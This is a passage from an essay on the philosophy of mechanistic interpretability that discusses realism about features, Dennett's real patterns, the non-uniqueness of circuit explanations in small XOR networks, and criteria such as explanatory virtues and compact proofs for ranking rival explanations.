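John Dupré defends "promiscuous realism", the view that there are many real kinds, which cut across one another, and that people with different purposes pick out different ones. Botanists long placed onions in the same family as lilies. Cooks don't use that grouping, but their own categories also reflect real similarities, such as flavour. In a language model, one direction might be active on French text and another on legal text. Neither group contains the other, since there are French poems and English contracts, but Dupré could count both as kinds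 if each supports its own inferences. He needn't accept every grouping as a kind, and a group made up of French poems and tennis scores would probably support no inferences of its own.

Conventionalists deny that any of these groupings is privileged by nature. They would treat "the French direction" as one useful description of the network among others. They then have to explain why it is useful, including why raising activation along this direction produces French when raising it along a random one doesn't.

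Conventions play some part. A researcher has to decide how high the value must be to count as active, and whether Haitian Creole counts as French. But researchers can still make discoveries about a group whose boundaries are set by convention. For example, societies decide who counts as married, but researchers had to discover that married and unmarried men differ in life expectancy in many societies. Similarly, a threshold chosen for convenience may pick out inputs that affect the rest of the network in similar ways.

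### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's 1991 article "Real Patterns" is mainly about beliefs, and takes a middle position among the views it compares. Goedecke summarises these views in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*. Fodor thought that beliefs correspond directly to physical things in the brain. Dennett thought that they needn't, but that they are real enough because we can predict behaviour so well by attributing them. Richard Rorty thought that attributing beliefs reveals our own ways of describing people, and Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace the idea of belief altogether. Goedecke points out that one could take any of these views about the concepts in a language model.

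Dennett uses compression as the test for a pattern, so a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list. Suppose a researcher records whether the French direction is active on each of 1,000 tokens in a text. A complete list takes 1,000 bits, one per token. Someone who has the text could instead use the description "active on French tokens, with ten exceptions." Identifying one token among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the exceptions take about 100 bits and the rule only a few more. By this test, the pattern is real despite its exceptions.

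Dennett accepted that two patterns could fit equally well. Another researcher might find that "active in passages with accented letters" also has ten exceptions, but different ones. The two rules differ on 20 tokens and compress the record by about the same amount. Dennett thought there might be no deeper fact about which of two such descriptions of beliefs was right. We shouldn't conclude this so quickly about a network, because the researcher can remove the accents from a French passage and see whether the direction is still active.

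A description's length should also include any decoder it depends on. Goedecke doesn't know enough German to recognise its verbs, but imagines a mind reader who does. By combining Goedecke's reactions to various strings of letters, the mind reader could find a pattern in Goedecke's brain that occurs at every German verb, but the mind reader would be supplying the knowledge of German. If we count the rules for recognising German verbs as part of the description, the saving in length may disappear. The elaborate translations in the triviality theorem would often fail for the same reason.

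Futrell and Mahowald (2026) also appeal to real patterns in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to commentaries on their article about what language models can teach linguists. They hold that the structures linguists describe are real patterns, in people and in language models, even if no single circuit corresponds to a rule of grammar. They compare these structures to beliefs, such as the belief that the moon is not made of cheese. People believe this though most have never had the thought, so probably nothing in their heads consistently corresponds to it.

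Two commentators, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman, question whether this gets Dennett's idea backwards. In Dennett's best-known illustration, the Game of Life, a few simple rules applied to a grid of cells produce complex moving shapes. In language, by contrast, the low level is messy and the theory above it is tidy. Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are also high-level patterns in a very complicated system. This seems right, since Dennett's test doesn't require the lower level to be simple. But by the same test, a grammatical category could be a real pattern in a model's sentences even if no feature inside the model represents it, so a successful theory of grammar may not reveal how to divide the model.

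Another commentator, Raphaël Millière, hopes that interpretability will reveal which algorithms models use for linguistic tasks. Futrell and Mahowald share some of his enthusiasm but doubt that it will give clean answers about "which algorithms are the real ones". They expect researchers to show, for example, that related grammatical constructions depend on the same part of a network, but not to find a circuit that implements a rule exactly. They add that a brain wouldn't meet that standard either.

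### Many explanations of one small network

A network might also have no correct decomposition. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that these models represent things largely as a whole and not through stable, local parts. Some local parts do seem to exist, such as the neuron for the programming language Go, but a few clear cases are compatible with a model whose representations are mostly global.

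*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines the opposite possibility, that a network has too many decompositions. It takes the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if the field's own criteria rule out every incompatible alternative. Pluralists expect explanations to differ when their purposes differ, so the researchers kept the purpose and the method of simplification fixed.

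They trained small networks on logical tasks such as XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate it, including:

- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The two formulas have different intermediate results. In the first, the OR is 1 and the AND is 0 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the second, the two bracketed parts are 1 and 0 for (1, 0), but 0 and 1 for (0, 1). The formulas are therefore rival hypotheses about what happens inside a network, even though their outputs are always the same.

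The researchers examined one XOR network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, in two ways. First, they listed every circuit in the network that could compute XOR perfectly by itself, and every consistent way to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 labellings each. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched them perfectly under interchange interventions. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

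Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one labelled circuit. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

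These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, and so outputs 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (1, 0) or (0, 1), and 2 for (1, 1). If we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", the neuron is an OR gate. If we count only activations above 1.5, it is an AND gate. Both labels partially describe a neuron that counts active inputs, but a researcher who allows only two-valued labels has to treat them as competing. Many of the labellings may be incomplete in the same way.

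The number of circuits is harder to explain away, but a circuit that can compute XOR by itself is only sufficient, and the intact network may not rely on it. A mechanism and its backup would both count as perfect circuits. Méloux and colleagues recognise that the criteria need strengthening, and suggest that researchers account for all of a network's states and justify every omission causally. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for needing one more neuron.

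More encouragingly, when Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no significant change after that. Perhaps computing more gates leaves a network less spare capacity for alternatives. Language models perform far more tasks but are also far larger, so it is hard to know which effect would dominate. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, but think that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in large models should show why.

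Having several explanations of one network has been compared to having two standard formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different entities but give identical predictions. Rival explanations of a network seldom give identical predictions, because researchers can set any neuron to any value and test what each explanation implies. For example, raising the activation of the neuron that adds its inputs, from 1 to 2, should have an effect downstream if the neuron works as an AND gate but not if it works as an OR gate. The experiments are therefore good evidence that current criteria fail to select one explanation, but weaker evidence that no explanation is uniquely correct.

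### Ranking rival explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think there is a fact about which decomposition of a network is correct. They argue that a network that generalises must have learned some of the structure in its data, and that the internal structures it uses amount to an implicit explanation of its behaviour. They call this the "ur-explanation" and hold that it is unique. They count a researcher's explanation as faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations in every layer.

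Their argument adapts a well-known one for scientific realism, that it would be a miracle if scientific theories predicted so much without being roughly true. It would also be a miracle if networks handled new data so well without representing anything real, or if an explanation predicted the activations in every layer without roughly matching the ur-explanation. This gives some reason to trust successful explanations, but not to think that only one could succeed. Requiring explanations to match activations would still eliminate some rivals in the XOR experiment. The explanation "counts the active inputs" predicts whether the neuron that adds its inputs is at 0, 1 or 2, while "OR gate" doesn't distinguish 1 from 2.

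A unique ur-explanation might also be beyond human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, without giving an argument, that people can understand most, or perhaps all, of what matters to the behaviour of such networks. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It would be false if networks depended heavily on "alien concepts" that no translation could make intelligible to us.

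They also accept that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and goals. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, but guaranteeing its safety requires a precise one. There can still be a unique ur-explanation, since one structure can have many useful summaries, and the reader's purpose determines how much detail a summary needs, not whether that detail is correct.

A companion paper considers how to choose between rivals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from a real dispute in which two research groups gave incompatible accounts of how the same model performed an algebraic task. They propose comparing explanations by their "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity, success on new data, and unification, which means explaining several observations together. A further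 virtue, taken from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. An explanation E has this virtue if no small edit would raise its score on

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where P(data | E) is the probability that E gives to the observations, and k(E) measures how complicated E is.

For example, the rule that the French direction is active on French tokens was correct for 990 of 1,000 tokens. If the rule gives each of its predictions a probability of 99%, each exception lowers the score by log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Adding "except token 417" would recover those bits but take about 10 bits to state, so the score would fall. If eight of the exceptions are French names in English text, adding "and on French names" would recover about 53 bits. If that clause took 20 bits to state, the score would rise by 33. The formula therefore favors revisions that cover many cases over patches for single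 exceptions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think SAEs may be too easy to vary, because researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary. They report that researchers avoided unwanted feature splitting and obtained a unique explanation by minimising the length of the whole description instead of the number of active latents, which is the usual measure of simplicity.

In the example of three colours and three shapes, counting active latents favours a dictionary with a latent for each of the nine combinations, while measuring the whole description favours separate latents for colours and shapes. If the combinations are equally common, specifying one takes about 3.2 bits with either dictionary, but the dictionary of combinations takes longer to write down because it has nine entries instead of six.

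An explanation can therefore be the single simplest by one measure of simplicity but not by another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the choice of measure an open question and note that explanatory virtues can conflict. Suppose one explanation predicts 90% of a model's behaviour in 20 pages, a second predicts 95% in 40 pages, and a third predicts 93% in 50 pages. We can discard the third because it is both less accurate and longer than the second, but choosing between the first two depends on whether 5 more percentage points of accuracy justify 20 more pages.

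They are most hopeful about compact proofs, which use an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Running the model on every possible input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A good explanation allows a much shorter proof of a bound that is nearly as strong, so researchers can compare explanations by the length of the proof and the strength of the bound. Nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

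Wilson Wu and colleagues applied this method to the disputed algebraic task in 2024. They found structure in the networks that both earlier accounts had missed, and used it to give a fuller description as a step towards unifying the two accounts. At least in this case, the conflict was partly a sign that neither account was complete.
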